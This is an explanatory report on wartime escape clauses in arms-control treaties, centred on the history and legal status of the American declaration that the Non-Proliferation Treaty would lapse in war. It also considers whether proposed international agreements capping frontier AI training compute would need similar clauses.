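# Wartime escape clauses in arms treaties and whether frontier AI safety agreements need them

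## What is a wartime escape clause, and how does it differ from withdrawal?

A wartime escape clause is a treaty provision, or an understanding the parties have recorded alongside the treaty, that frees a party from some or all of its treaty duties because of war. Such clauses appear mainly in arms control agreements, which limit weapons or the technology behind them. A state that promises not to build or acquire something gives up a possible means of defence, so its government will want to know whether the promise still binds if another state attacks. Often it would like the limit to lapse in that case, but it will be less happy for its rivals to have the same freedom, and it may well disagree with them about what counts as an attack.

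Negotiators have faced this problem mostly over warships and nuclear weapons. States that agreed to limit the most capable AI systems, as some researchers propose, would face it too, because those systems have obvious military uses.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Much of the argument about war and arms treaties goes back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the states that already had them. In the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Article I forbids states with nuclear weapons to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive or make them. Article III requires those same states to accept inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards, by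 the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article X gives every party a right to withdraw.

Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which met in Geneva from 1962 with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. Five of its members came from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance, though France never took its seat. The co-chairs settled the central articles largely between themselves and then presented drafts to the other members.

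War was an awkward subject because of nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement under which allies without nuclear weapons train to deliver American ones. The warheads stay in American custody in peacetime, but allied aircraft would carry them in a war, which looks much like the transfer that Articles I and II forbid. The United States therefore told its allies and the Soviet Union that the treaty would no longer be controlling once war came. The Soviet co-chair received this declaration and the United States consulted some of the committee's members, but the committee did not adopt it.

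### Six ways to provide for war

The American declaration is the best-known example of *release in war*, in which a treaty's duties stop, or a party may suspend them, when war begins. The declaration is not part of the treaty's text.

*Suspension* is a temporary halt, after which the duties are meant to resume. A wartime release can take this form, but states also suspend treaties for other reasons. Russia, for example, announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, citing alleged American non-compliance (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

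*Withdrawal after notice* ends a state's membership altogether. Article X of the NPT, a typical example, lets a party leave after a notice period of three months if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Arms-control lawyers have often copied this formula, which this report calls an extraordinary-events clause.

Drafters can also *exclude military matters from the start*. The NPT's safeguards cover nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", so they do not apply to material in a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. War does not change this, because the safeguards never covered that use.

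A treaty can also *bind its parties during war*, the opposite of releasing them. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, but a state that is party to an armed conflict remains bound until that conflict ends. Its drafters evidently thought a ban on nuclear weapons would matter most in wartime.

Finally, a treaty may be *silent* about war. The NPT, for example, uses the word "war" in its preamble but in none of its eleven articles. When the text doesn't settle whether a treaty still applies in wartime, lawyers have to argue from the general law of treaties and from whatever the negotiators told one another.

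These labels fit individual clauses better than whole treaties. Four of them apply to the NPT alone: its articles do not address war, it has an extraordinary-events clause, its inspections exclude some military activity, and one of its principal drafters declared that the treaty would lapse in war.

### Why a right to withdraw is not the same thing

A government under attack could use the withdrawal article, since an invasion is surely an extraordinary event and Article X lets the state that wants to leave make that judgment. Why, then, would anyone want a separate clause for war?

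The clearest difference is speed. A wartime escape clause can release a state from its obligations at once, whereas withdrawal can take months. The NPT requires three months' notice, so a state that was attacked on 1 March and gave notice the same day would still have to comply fully until 1 June, by which time it might have lost the war. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires six months' notice, according to the article-by-article analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

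The grounds also differ, because an extraordinary-events clause covers much more than war. In August 1995, President Clinton explained that the United States might invoke the one in the test-ban treaty if his advisers could no longer certify that a crucial type of American warhead was safe and reliable. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states. When North Korea used one to announce its departure from the NPT in 2003, it complained of American policy and of a resolution by the nuclear inspectorate. Neither state was responding to the outbreak of war with another party. Yet the clause may not cover every war, because the events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, and a purely conventional invasion is not obviously related to nuclear weapons.

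Withdrawal is also public, and it ends all of a state's treaty duties at once. Under Article X, the departing state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council in writing and explain what events led it to leave. Its duties to accept inspectors and not to build weapons both end when the notice period does. A wartime release can be narrower and may not require any notice, which suits a government in the first hours of a war. Its treaty partners have less reason to like this, since they could lose both the warning and the explanation.

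A formal right to withdraw also does not guarantee an undisputed exit. North Korea first gave notice in 1993 and took it back before the notice period ended. Many parties have never recognised its second withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United States still treats it as a violator of the treaty. A wartime release that each state could declare for itself would invite the same dispute at a worse time, during a war.

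### Four choices inside any clause

Anyone who drafts a wartime escape clause has to settle four things, whether or not the text spells them out.

The first is the trigger, the event that activates the clause. "War" is unclear and can be too narrow, because governments rarely declare war now, and a blockade or a crippling cyberattack may do as much harm as an invasion without anyone calling it war. "Armed conflict" is too broad. A great power is quite often party to some armed conflict, so this trigger would free it from a nuclear treaty because it was bombing insurgents on another continent. A narrower trigger might require an armed attack on the party itself or on an ally, or a war between parties to the treaty.

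An escape clause must also specify who decides that the trigger has occurred. The NPT's withdrawal article lets a party leave if it "decides" that its interests are in jeopardy. Letting each state judge for itself is quick, and a state that fears for its survival is unlikely to accept anything else. But it also lets a state that only wants to escape the limit use a war as a pretext. Drafters could give the decision to the other parties or to the Security Council, but the attacker may have a vote among the parties or a veto in the Council.

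The third choice is which duties the clause lifts. A clause for the NPT could let allies receive American warheads in wartime but still forbid them to make their own. A clause could also lift a treaty's limits but keep its inspections, or do the reverse. It might free a state only from its duties to its enemy and keep its duties to neutral parties in force, but this works badly for a promise not to possess something, because a state cannot keep that promise to one country while breaking it to another.

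Finally, the suspended duties may not resume. Drafters can specify that the duties resume when hostilities end, but then someone must decide when the hostilities have ended, and a state that built the forbidden weapon during the war would have to give it up. New START is a discouraging example. Russia suspended the treaty without withdrawing from it, and the treaty expired before Russia resumed participation.

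### What an AI agreement would limit

A frontier AI agreement is an agreement, chiefly between states, to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists, so the details here come from proposals. The most common limit they propose is a training-compute ceiling, a cap on the number of computing operations that anyone may use to train one AI model.

Training is the stage at which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, by working through enormous amounts of text and other data. Every step is arithmetic, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP: one multiplication or addition is one operation. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of adjustable values times the number of pieces of data (tokens, roughly word fragments). A model with 70 billion values and 15 trillion tokens therefore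 takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

More computation has generally produced more capable models, so a treaty can use the amount of computation as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to define.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22, according to MIRI's summary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The limit is severe, since about 30 models had already been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to a 2025 estimate cited in the summary.

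Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under such a ceiling, and MIRI would restrict some research for this reason. Finke is interested in how a ceiling might later be raised. A relaxation condition loosens the limits for all parties once it is met, for example when they agree that researchers have learned to control more powerful systems. An escape clause also loosens the agreement, but a relaxation condition applies when the danger has shrunk. The outbreak of war doesn't show that the danger has shrunk, and war may well increase it.

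### Why the parties would have to check on one another

A ceiling is effective only if others can tell whether a state is respecting it. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Verification, meaning the inspections and measurements parties use to check compliance, is supposed to provide that confidence without requiring trust.

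Software is easy to copy and hide, so verification would focus mostly on hardware. MIRI relies on a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Under the draft, states would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into facilities open to monitoring. Developers would report large training runs in advance, with their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each run. Either country could also request an inspection at short notice.

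The draft starts with such small clusters because they would take years to reach the ceiling. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that lower rate, sixteen H100s would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 would need about seven hours. So whether a state could break the ceiling quickly depends almost entirely on how many chips it has and who is watching them.

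Opinions differ on how well this would work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit, but rival powers have not yet tried this with each other.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty between states limiting frontier AI training is in force. Finke describes efforts towards one as "still in very early stages", and this year's talks between the United States and China fit that description. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*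 (2026) reports that, before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that President Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. President Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that he rejected strong regulation the same day. The most definite result came a day later, when Bessent described an understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi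 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this caps anyone's training runs. A wartime release would also make little sense for the understanding on military operations, because it covers how states fight and would govern almost nothing if it lapsed when fighting began. A ceiling on training compute would also limit states in peacetime, so a wartime release from it is at least conceivable.

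## What did the United States say about the NPT in wartime, and who agreed?

The United States made its declaration to keep the treaty from disrupting nuclear sharing, which was already in place when the negotiations began. Following a single bomb from its storage site to its target shows why this required an exception for war.

### How nuclear sharing works

According to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, the first American nuclear weapons arrived in Europe in September 1954, and there were thousands by 1960. Under a principle that dates from a NATO summit in December 1957, the United States would keep custody of the warheads, with the host country's consent, and allies would operate many of the aircraft, missiles and guns that could deliver them. Only the American President could release a warhead for use.

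Nassauer, a critic of the arrangement, explains how it works for aircraft in *Nuclear Weapons, NATO, and the EU* (2000). In peacetime, American soldiers guard the bombs at bases in the host country. The host's air force flies planes that can carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, and its pilots train to drop both. Its units also help plan particular missions, including the target and the size of the explosion. Each bomb has an electronic lock, called a Permissive Action Link, and only the American guards can enter the code. Entering the wrong code several times disables the weapon. By 2000, the stock had shrunk to at most 180 bombs in six countries.

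In a war, the President would first have to decide to use the weapons. The guards would then unlock the bomb, and the allied pilot would take off with it. Nassauer holds that control passes at takeoff, because no American can then physically stop the pilot. Alberque holds that the weapons pass to NATO slightly earlier, when the President releases them, and notes that NATO's supreme commander in Europe is always an American. On either account, a pilot from a country without nuclear weapons would be carrying a live one. Nassauer quotes a 1964 memorandum by a US National Security Council staff member, who wrote that such allies in effect "become nuclear powers in times of war".

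The United States gave an inaccurate account of the peacetime arrangement. On 28 June 1966 William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was the American co-chair of the ENDC, told the committee that NATO allies did not store, transport or aim American nuclear weapons, or attach them to planes or missiles. U. Alexis Johnson (1966), a State Department official, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the allies did transport, aim and attach them: they "do all of these things although under our control". An officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff had cleared Foster's statement on the theory that a weapon nobody had yet keyed to fire was merely "a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Johnson doubted that anyone could defend this definition in public.

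In peacetime, the lock and the American guard kept the allies from being nuclear powers. Allied troops could handle the bomb and even mount it under their own aircraft, but they couldn't set it off.

### Why the treaty needed a peacetime-only reading

Article I of the NPT, as reprinted in NATO's collection of declassified documents, *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*, bars transfers of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Neither Article I nor Article II has an exception for allies or for war.

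American custody answers the objection while the bomb stays locked, but not once the President has released it and an allied pilot has taken off. The United States could then argue that it still had not really transferred anything, because an American had decided to fire. Its draft treaty supported this argument by defining control as the ability to fire a weapon without the agreement of an existing nuclear state. The Soviets attacked that definition as far too large a loophole. Alternatively, the United States could argue that the treaty had stopped applying by then.

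American officials discussed the second argument in July 1966, in memoranda that Johnson passed to Rusk. Rusk had circulated a draft that would forbid nuclear states to give others "physical access" to nuclear weapons. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, asked how the ban would fit with what the United States might do "during an emergency or in time of war". Two of Rusk's other advisers offered an answer.

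Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, based his argument on American law. The Atomic Energy Act already prohibited giving nuclear weapons to other countries, and the government had always justified nuclear sharing on the theory that no transfer took place until the President decided to use the weapons "in the face of actual or imminent hostilities". The President's powers as commander in chief would then override the statute. Fisher thought the treaty would work the same way and that the allies knew it. If the Soviets raised the use of nuclear weapons, he wanted to tell them that use mattered only in war, "a situation in which this treaty would have little relevance". The analogy is flawed because the President's constitutional powers, even if they override an act of Congress, do not release the United States from a promise to another country.

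Leonard Meeker, the State Department's Legal Adviser, read the draft treaty as allowing a nuclear state to transfer weapons to allies once full-scale hostilities had begun or were clearly imminent. He reasoned that a non-proliferation treaty is meant to make nuclear war less likely by limiting the number of governments that can start one. In his view, a plan to hand some weapons to allies does not defeat this purpose if the nuclear state keeps control of them until it decides that it must use them in the common defence. He thought it would be difficult to write this exception into the text and that it might be better to leave it implicit.

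Meeker had a precedent in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty also prohibits "any other nuclear explosion", which, taken literally, would cover a bomb dropped in war, but his office had told the Senate that it did not. In that case, though, both sides wanted the exception and had openly taken the same view of it. In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the Senate's debate, a senator quotes a Soviet statement that the ban would not stop Moscow from using nuclear weapons against aggressors who started a war.

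Meeker evidently saw that the NPT might turn out differently, because he added that if the United States left the wartime exception implicit, it should make "perfectly clear at Geneva" what it was doing. Otherwise, others might later accuse it of negotiating "under false pretenses".

### "All bets were off": September 1966

The Soviet Union cared mostly about West Germany. For several years the United States had promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries, and Moscow saw it as a way to give the Germans a share in nuclear weapons. When Rusk met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in New York on 22 September 1966, Gromyko wanted a treaty that barred transfers through alliances as well as to individual countries. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966) for that day, Rusk replies that only the President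 could order the firing of American nuclear weapons.

They met again for dinner at the Soviet mission on 24 September. Gromyko began by asking for precise language. He said that after signing, the two sides would go home to Washington and Moscow and could no longer settle differences of interpretation. Later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the 24th, Rusk said that they were discussing only peacetime and that once a war broke out, "all bets were off". He added that they were not discussing decisions to go to war either, since the allies would have to take part in those.

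Gromyko answered that these were political considerations, whereas he and Rusk were discussing nuclear weapons as such. He did not object, but he did not clearly agree either, and he may have been replying only to Rusk's second point. Near the end Rusk said that they had "usefully excluded three questions": what would happen if war came, the political decision whether to go to war, and political relations among states. Gromyko did not dispute the list and suggested that their negotiators meet again.

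Alberque writes that on this occasion "both sides agreed" that the treaty would not deal with control over nuclear weapons in a general war. His account goes further than the American record, in which Rusk states the point twice and Gromyko does not dispute it.

### What the Soviet record leaves out

*The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a secret Soviet summary from October 1966 that the Russian Foreign Ministry published in 2020, covers Gromyko's conversations with American officials that autumn. Much of it matches the American version. Rusk claims that the two sides agree on 99 per cent of the problem, and he mentions that allies might help to pay for American weapons on their territory. In both versions he proposes near the end to set something aside, but in the Soviet one he names only the general political relations among members of an alliance. His proposal there does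 not include the situation in the event of war or the remark that all bets would be off.

Two smaller differences point the same way. In the American record of 24 September, Rusk undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly. In the Soviet summary, he promises that the United States will "never, under any circumstances" do so. In the Soviet account of 22 September, Rusk says that only the President could order the use of American nuclear weapons, even in an alliance fighting a war. The American version has the same assurance about alliances but does not mention war. A Soviet official who had only the Soviet summary would have found just one remark by Rusk about who would control American weapons during a war, and in that remark American restraint continues.

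Rusk very likely said what the Americans wrote down. The American interpreter drafted a long account that follows the conversation turn by turn, and Rusk's office approved it two days later. The Soviet text, by contrast, condenses several meetings into one briefing, concentrates on the transfers to alliances that Gromyko was trying to stop, and reached English through two translations. Still, the Soviet summary makes it less likely that Gromyko left the dinner thinking he had agreed to an exception for war.

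But Rusk soon treated the matter as settled. On 17 October, in guidance for a briefing of NATO's governing council, he said Gromyko agreed that they were not discussing wartime. He explained that all bets were off in a war, and that treaties did not normally restrain what countries at war felt obliged to do. He did not say when Gromyko had agreed or in what words. The two men had met again on 10 October, and Gromyko may have said more then, but Alberque's account of that meeting covers nuclear planning, consultation and West Germany, and does not mention war.

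Rusk's explanation is also ambiguous. It could be a prediction that states at war tend to ignore treaties, which Gromyko could have accepted without conceding anything about law, or a legal claim that the NPT would no longer bind anyone. In September and October Rusk seems to have moved between the two without distinguishing them.

Two days before the guidance, Rusk had sent President Johnson the draft of Article I for approval, with five assurances about its effects. The first was that it would not disturb existing arrangements, and the second was that it would not affect a NATO decision to go to war. Rusk did not include an assurance that the treaty would lapse in war, although the first assurance depended on that lapse.

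### Four questions and four answers

The West Germans wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had accepted. In January 1967 Foster answered twelve detailed questions from the West German ambassador to Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, and a colleague. Foster told them that the Soviets agreed the treaty would not hold during a general war, but warned them not to expect Soviet enthusiasm for some of the American interpretations. Alberque places the meeting in Bonn, but his source is a State Department telegram of 18 January, which NATO lists in the second volume of its collection as sent from Washington.

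By then Fisher's stated aim was "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction" when the administration explained the treaty in public, and the Americans did not need a Soviet signature. Rusk wrote in February that it would be hard to pretend there was a treaty at all if the two governments publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point. But if the Soviets did not challenge an American statement, the United States would be in a strong position.

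The Americans cut the twelve questions to four and gave their allies the answers in writing on 4 April. The allies approved the document after long arguments about European unity and inspections. On 28 April Foster handed it to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chair of the ENDC.

The first answer was that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited. The prohibitions covered bombs and warheads, so the United States could still supply aircraft and missiles. The second was that NATO could go on planning and consulting about nuclear defence. The fourth was that a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France.

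The third question was whether the treaty prohibited the United States from deploying nuclear weapons on the territory of non-nuclear allies. The American answer, which Alberque prints in full in an annex, was that the treaty does not deal with such deployments because they "do not involve any transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them". This holds only until there is a decision to go to war, and from that moment the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

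These last two clauses were the whole of the American position on war, and they came at the end of an answer about something else. They leave open most of the questions a wartime escape clause has to settle. They don't specify whether the President, NATO or the country under attack makes the decision to go to war, and they don't require that fighting has begun. Because "the treaty" ceases to be controlling, and not only its ban on transfers, an ally could, on a literal reading, also start building its own nuclear weapons. The clauses also don't specify which countries are released or what happens when the war ends. The Americans probably didn't intend anything so broad. They wanted to protect nuclear sharing, which a narrower sentence about American warheads would have done.

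### What Roshchin said afterwards

The Soviets made no comment on 28 April, and accounts of the episode often stop there. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an internal history that was secret until 2018, also covers the next five weeks.

On 11 May Foster read Roshchin a statement from Rusk, which described the answers as what the United States had told its allies and would tell the Senate, not a "formal instrument or secret understanding" connected with the treaty. Rusk called them "basic to our attitude" towards the treaty. He did not require any Soviet comment, but said that very serious problems would arise if the Soviets officially opposed the interpretations at this late date. Roshchin replied that he understood.

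Later that month Roshchin responded that the Soviet Union would "not be bound by any unilateral interpretations" of the treaty, and that nobody was entitled to give one. He said the United States bore full responsibility for whatever it had told its allies. The answer about a European federation had provoked him, and he did not mention war, but the principle applied equally to all four answers. When Foster objected, Roshchin explained that he was not formally commenting on whether the interpretations were correct, only making sure that they did not bind his government, now or in the future.

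On 2 June Foster told Roshchin that, as the United States understood this, no country's interpretation could bind others without their agreement. He said the negotiations could continue on that basis. Roshchin promised to study the statement and added, as a personal view, that it might be better to agree on very important interpretations in advance. The two co-chairs did not do so, and five days later they settled on a joint draft that left only the article on inspections blank.

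Alberque is right that the Soviets did not raise the American answers in the committee afterwards. In private, however, they had put on record that the answers did not bind them, and Foster had accepted this, at least as a general principle.

According to Alberque, the Soviets did not object to the American answers because they had given up their larger aim of weakening NATO in exchange for a guarantee that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. This is plausible, since the draft ruled out the Multilateral Force, which had been the main Soviet worry for years, and a public quarrel over the answers might have lost Moscow the treaty. Nassauer, however, cites a declassified American document according to which the Soviets did not object because they did not know enough about how nuclear sharing worked. Both explanations could be true, but if the second is, Soviet silence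 is much weaker evidence of consent.

### Which war?

American officials described the trigger differently almost every time they brought it up.

| Date | Speaker and audience | What would release the parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | Meeker, within the State Department | Full-scale hostilities, begun or clearly imminent | Johnson |
| July 1966 | Fisher, to Rusk | A presidential decision to use the weapons, in actual or imminent hostilities | Johnson |
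| 24 September 1966 | Rusk, to Gromyko | War | U.S. Department of State |
| Late September 1966 | American negotiators, to their Soviet counterparts | Nuclear war | Alberque |
| January 1967 | Foster, to West German diplomats | General war | Alberque |
| 28 April 1967 | Foster, to Roshchin | A decision to go to war | U.S. Department of State |
| July 1968 | The administration, to senators | General war, meaning an East-West conflict | Nassauer |

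Later writers may have introduced some of this variation. Alberque also uses "general war" in describing the dinner of 24 September, where the American record has only "war", so the phrase may be his own in the January entry too. The remaining differences are large enough to matter.

Rusk cannot have meant that any war would be enough for release from the treaty. The United States was already fighting in Vietnam, which he and Gromyko discussed at the same dinner, so that condition would have been met before the treaty existed.

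An exception triggered by "nuclear war", by contrast, would begin too late to protect the arrangement it was for. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early, and if necessary first, against a Soviet attack with conventional forces. Allied pilots would therefore take off with American bombs before the first nuclear explosion, while the treaty still applied. "A decision to go to war" solves this problem by letting the side that wants release from the treaty create the trigger itself, before any fighting starts.

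"General war" falls somewhere between these. It excludes the Vietnam War and would probably include a conventional Soviet invasion of West Germany, but its limits are unclear. Nassauer notes that the term had a definition in American military strategy but that NATO neither defined nor used it.

### The preamble and the Senate

Fisher also looked for a basis for the exception in the treaty itself. According to Nassauer, he suggested that the preamble list preventing war as one of the treaty's purposes. If war broke out anyway, the United States could say that the treaty had failed in that purpose and no longer bound it or its allies. No memorandum by Fisher setting out this idea has been found so far, so the details are second-hand.

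The preamble's opening lines offer some support for Fisher's argument, since they mention the devastation of a nuclear war and the need to make every effort "to avert the danger of such a war". But "such a war" is a nuclear war, so the argument would at best support nuclear war as the trigger, which came too late for NATO's plans. The argument would also imply that the many treaties whose preambles express a hope for peace all lapse when that hope is disappointed, which few people would accept. The next section considers whether the argument works as law.

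Rusk signed the treaty for the United States on 1 July 1968, with President Johnson looking on, as a photograph in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) shows. The four questions and answers became public only after the signing, when the administration gave them to the Senate. Alberque dates this to 9 July, and Nassauer to 10 July at the earliest.

According to Nassauer, whose account is again the only one found so far, some senators were suspicious of the answer on war and asked what kind of war the administration had in mind. The administration replied that it meant general war. If two minor powers fought each other, the treaty would remain in force, but a conflict between East and West would be a general war, and the treaty would not bind NATO in it. This explanation, which the senators received after the signing ceremony, was clearer and much narrower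 than the text Roshchin had received, under which the treaty might stop applying after any decision to go to war.

Nassauer thinks the order of events was deliberate. A government that wants to attach its own understanding to a treaty would normally publish it when it signs and deposit it with the treaty, so that the other parties can respond. The United States instead presented its understanding at a Senate hearing, where Fisher said he now assumed that every signatory knew of it. Nassauer also reports that American officials travelling abroad had instructions not to explain nuclear sharing in too much detail, because doing so would make it easier for other countries to object. This is difficult to reconcile with Meeker's advice.

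Nuclear sharing was publicly known, however. Alberque points to discussion of it at the United Nations, in scholarly journals and in the *New York Times*, which ran an article headed "We Are Already Sharing the Bomb" in November 1965. Governments also had about twenty months to read the answers from the Senate hearing before the treaty entered into force in March 1970. But a government could know that American bombs were kept on German airfields without knowing that the United States thought the treaty would lapse in war. And in June 1966 Foster had denied to the ENDC that allied troops even transported the weapons.

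### What "agreed" can mean

The NATO allies asked the questions, discussed the written answers in April 1967 and approved them. Several allies, especially West Germany, might not have joined the treaty without those answers.

The Soviet Union is better described as having acquiesced than as having agreed. Gromyko heard the point in September 1966 and did not contest it. Foster told West German diplomats that the Soviets had agreed, and Rusk told others in the American government that Gromyko had, but no Soviet document found so far confirms it. Roshchin received the written version, said that he understood its status, and then refused to be bound by it. The United States got what Fisher had wanted, a Soviet government that did not contradict it in public. This was enough to get the treaty signed, but it left Moscow free to take a different view later, as Russia eventually did.

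The position of the remaining ENDC members is the hardest to establish. Nassauer says that the United States consulted some "key" members, but nobody has established which ones, when, or what they replied. In August 1967, when the co-chairs presented their joint draft, the United States prepared an explanatory note for governments beyond NATO, with interpretive material that it had already given to its allies. It is unclear whether that material included the answer on war.

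No record found so far shows the committee adopting the American declaration or voting on it. The committee's working methods could have allowed the declaration to bypass it. According to the State Department's history, attempts to set up working groups had failed, so members did business in plenary sessions, occasional informal meetings and private meetings between the two co-chairs. Foster gave Roshchin his four answers in the co-chairs' private meetings. Both men were acting as co-chairs of the ENDC, which may be why people later said that the committee had agreed, but a paper passed between them went to the other members only if one of the co-chairs chose to circulate it.

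## Can a treaty stop applying in war when its text does not say so?

The committee that negotiated the NPT never adopted the American declaration, so whether the treaty would lapse in a war depends on the general law of treaties. Under that law, most treaties continue when war breaks out, so the declaration was not redundant, and a clause releasing the parties to a new agreement would not be either. A state under attack has some ways to suspend a treaty, but they are slower and narrower than the release the United States claimed.

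### The Vienna Convention's ways out

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention took effect in 1980 and does not apply to treaties made before then, and the United States never joined it. But governments accept its main rules as customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they consider it obligatory. Colangelo (2025) notes in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* that the American government accepts them as customary law too.

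Suppose two states have joined a treaty banning a weapon, and one invades the other. The victim now wants to build the weapon, but the treaty does not mention war.

The simplest way for a party to leave a treaty is with the consent of all the others. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, as well as withdrawal in whatever way the treaty itself provides, and Article 57 has the same rule for suspension. But if one party invades another, the invaded country would need the invader's consent as well.

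Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no provision for leaving. A party can withdraw from one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. A right to leave after a year would be of little use to a country whose capital had just been captured. The NPT has a withdrawal clause, so Article 56 doesn't apply to it.

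Article 60 covers material breach, which is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many parties, a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Under a disarmament treaty, it could probably suspend its duties towards every party, because a single violation may radically change the position of them all. A victim of invasion could therefore use Article 60 if the invader had secretly built the banned weapon. It could not rely on the invasion alone, because that violates the UN Charter and not the weapons treaty.

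Under Article 61, a party can claim impossibility only if something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. If fighting made it impossible for inspectors to reach a laboratory, a party could suspend inspections for as long as that lasted. Impossibility would not excuse a party from a ban on building a weapon, because a party can always refrain from building one.

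A fundamental change of circumstances looks more promising, but Article 62 makes it difficult to invoke. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A party also can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations, which rules out the invader. The victim would struggle to show that the war was unforeseen, because people who negotiate arms treaties give war a lot of thought. The United States would have a particularly weak case under the NPT, because it told its allies and the Soviet Union in 1967 what would happen in a war.

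A state that invokes breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must notify the other parties and normally give them three months to object, although the Convention allows less time in cases of special urgency.

The Convention does not settle whether treaties survive a war. Under Article 73, it does not prejudge any question about a treaty that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. The International Law Commission, the group of lawyers that drafted the Convention for the UN, decided in 1963 to leave the subject out because it would have had to consider when the use of force is legal.

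### What the 2011 articles add

The International Law Commission took up the subject again in 2004. Its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) contains eighteen articles, an annex and a long commentary. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles that December but put off deciding whether to turn them into a convention, according to Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. The articles do not bind anyone by themselves, though a court would probably give them some weight.

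The main principle, in Article 3, is that an armed conflict does not by itself terminate or suspend a treaty, either between the enemies or between one of them and a state outside the war. Judges once thought otherwise. In 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations disappear with the first hostility, which is close to what Rusk told Gromyko at dinner. But that view was out of date well before 1966. The commentary quotes Arnold McNair, who wrote in a standard British textbook of 1961 that war does not in itself end treaty obligations between enemies.

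The Commission set out an order of inquiry rather than a presumption that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law supported such a presumption. A lawyer first checks whether the treaty has a provision on armed conflict. If it does, that provision prevails. If not, the lawyer applies the ordinary rules of interpretation. The lawyer turns to other factors, under Article 6, only if those rules give no clear answer. These factors include the treaty's subject matter, purpose and number of parties, and the war's territorial extent, intensity and duration.

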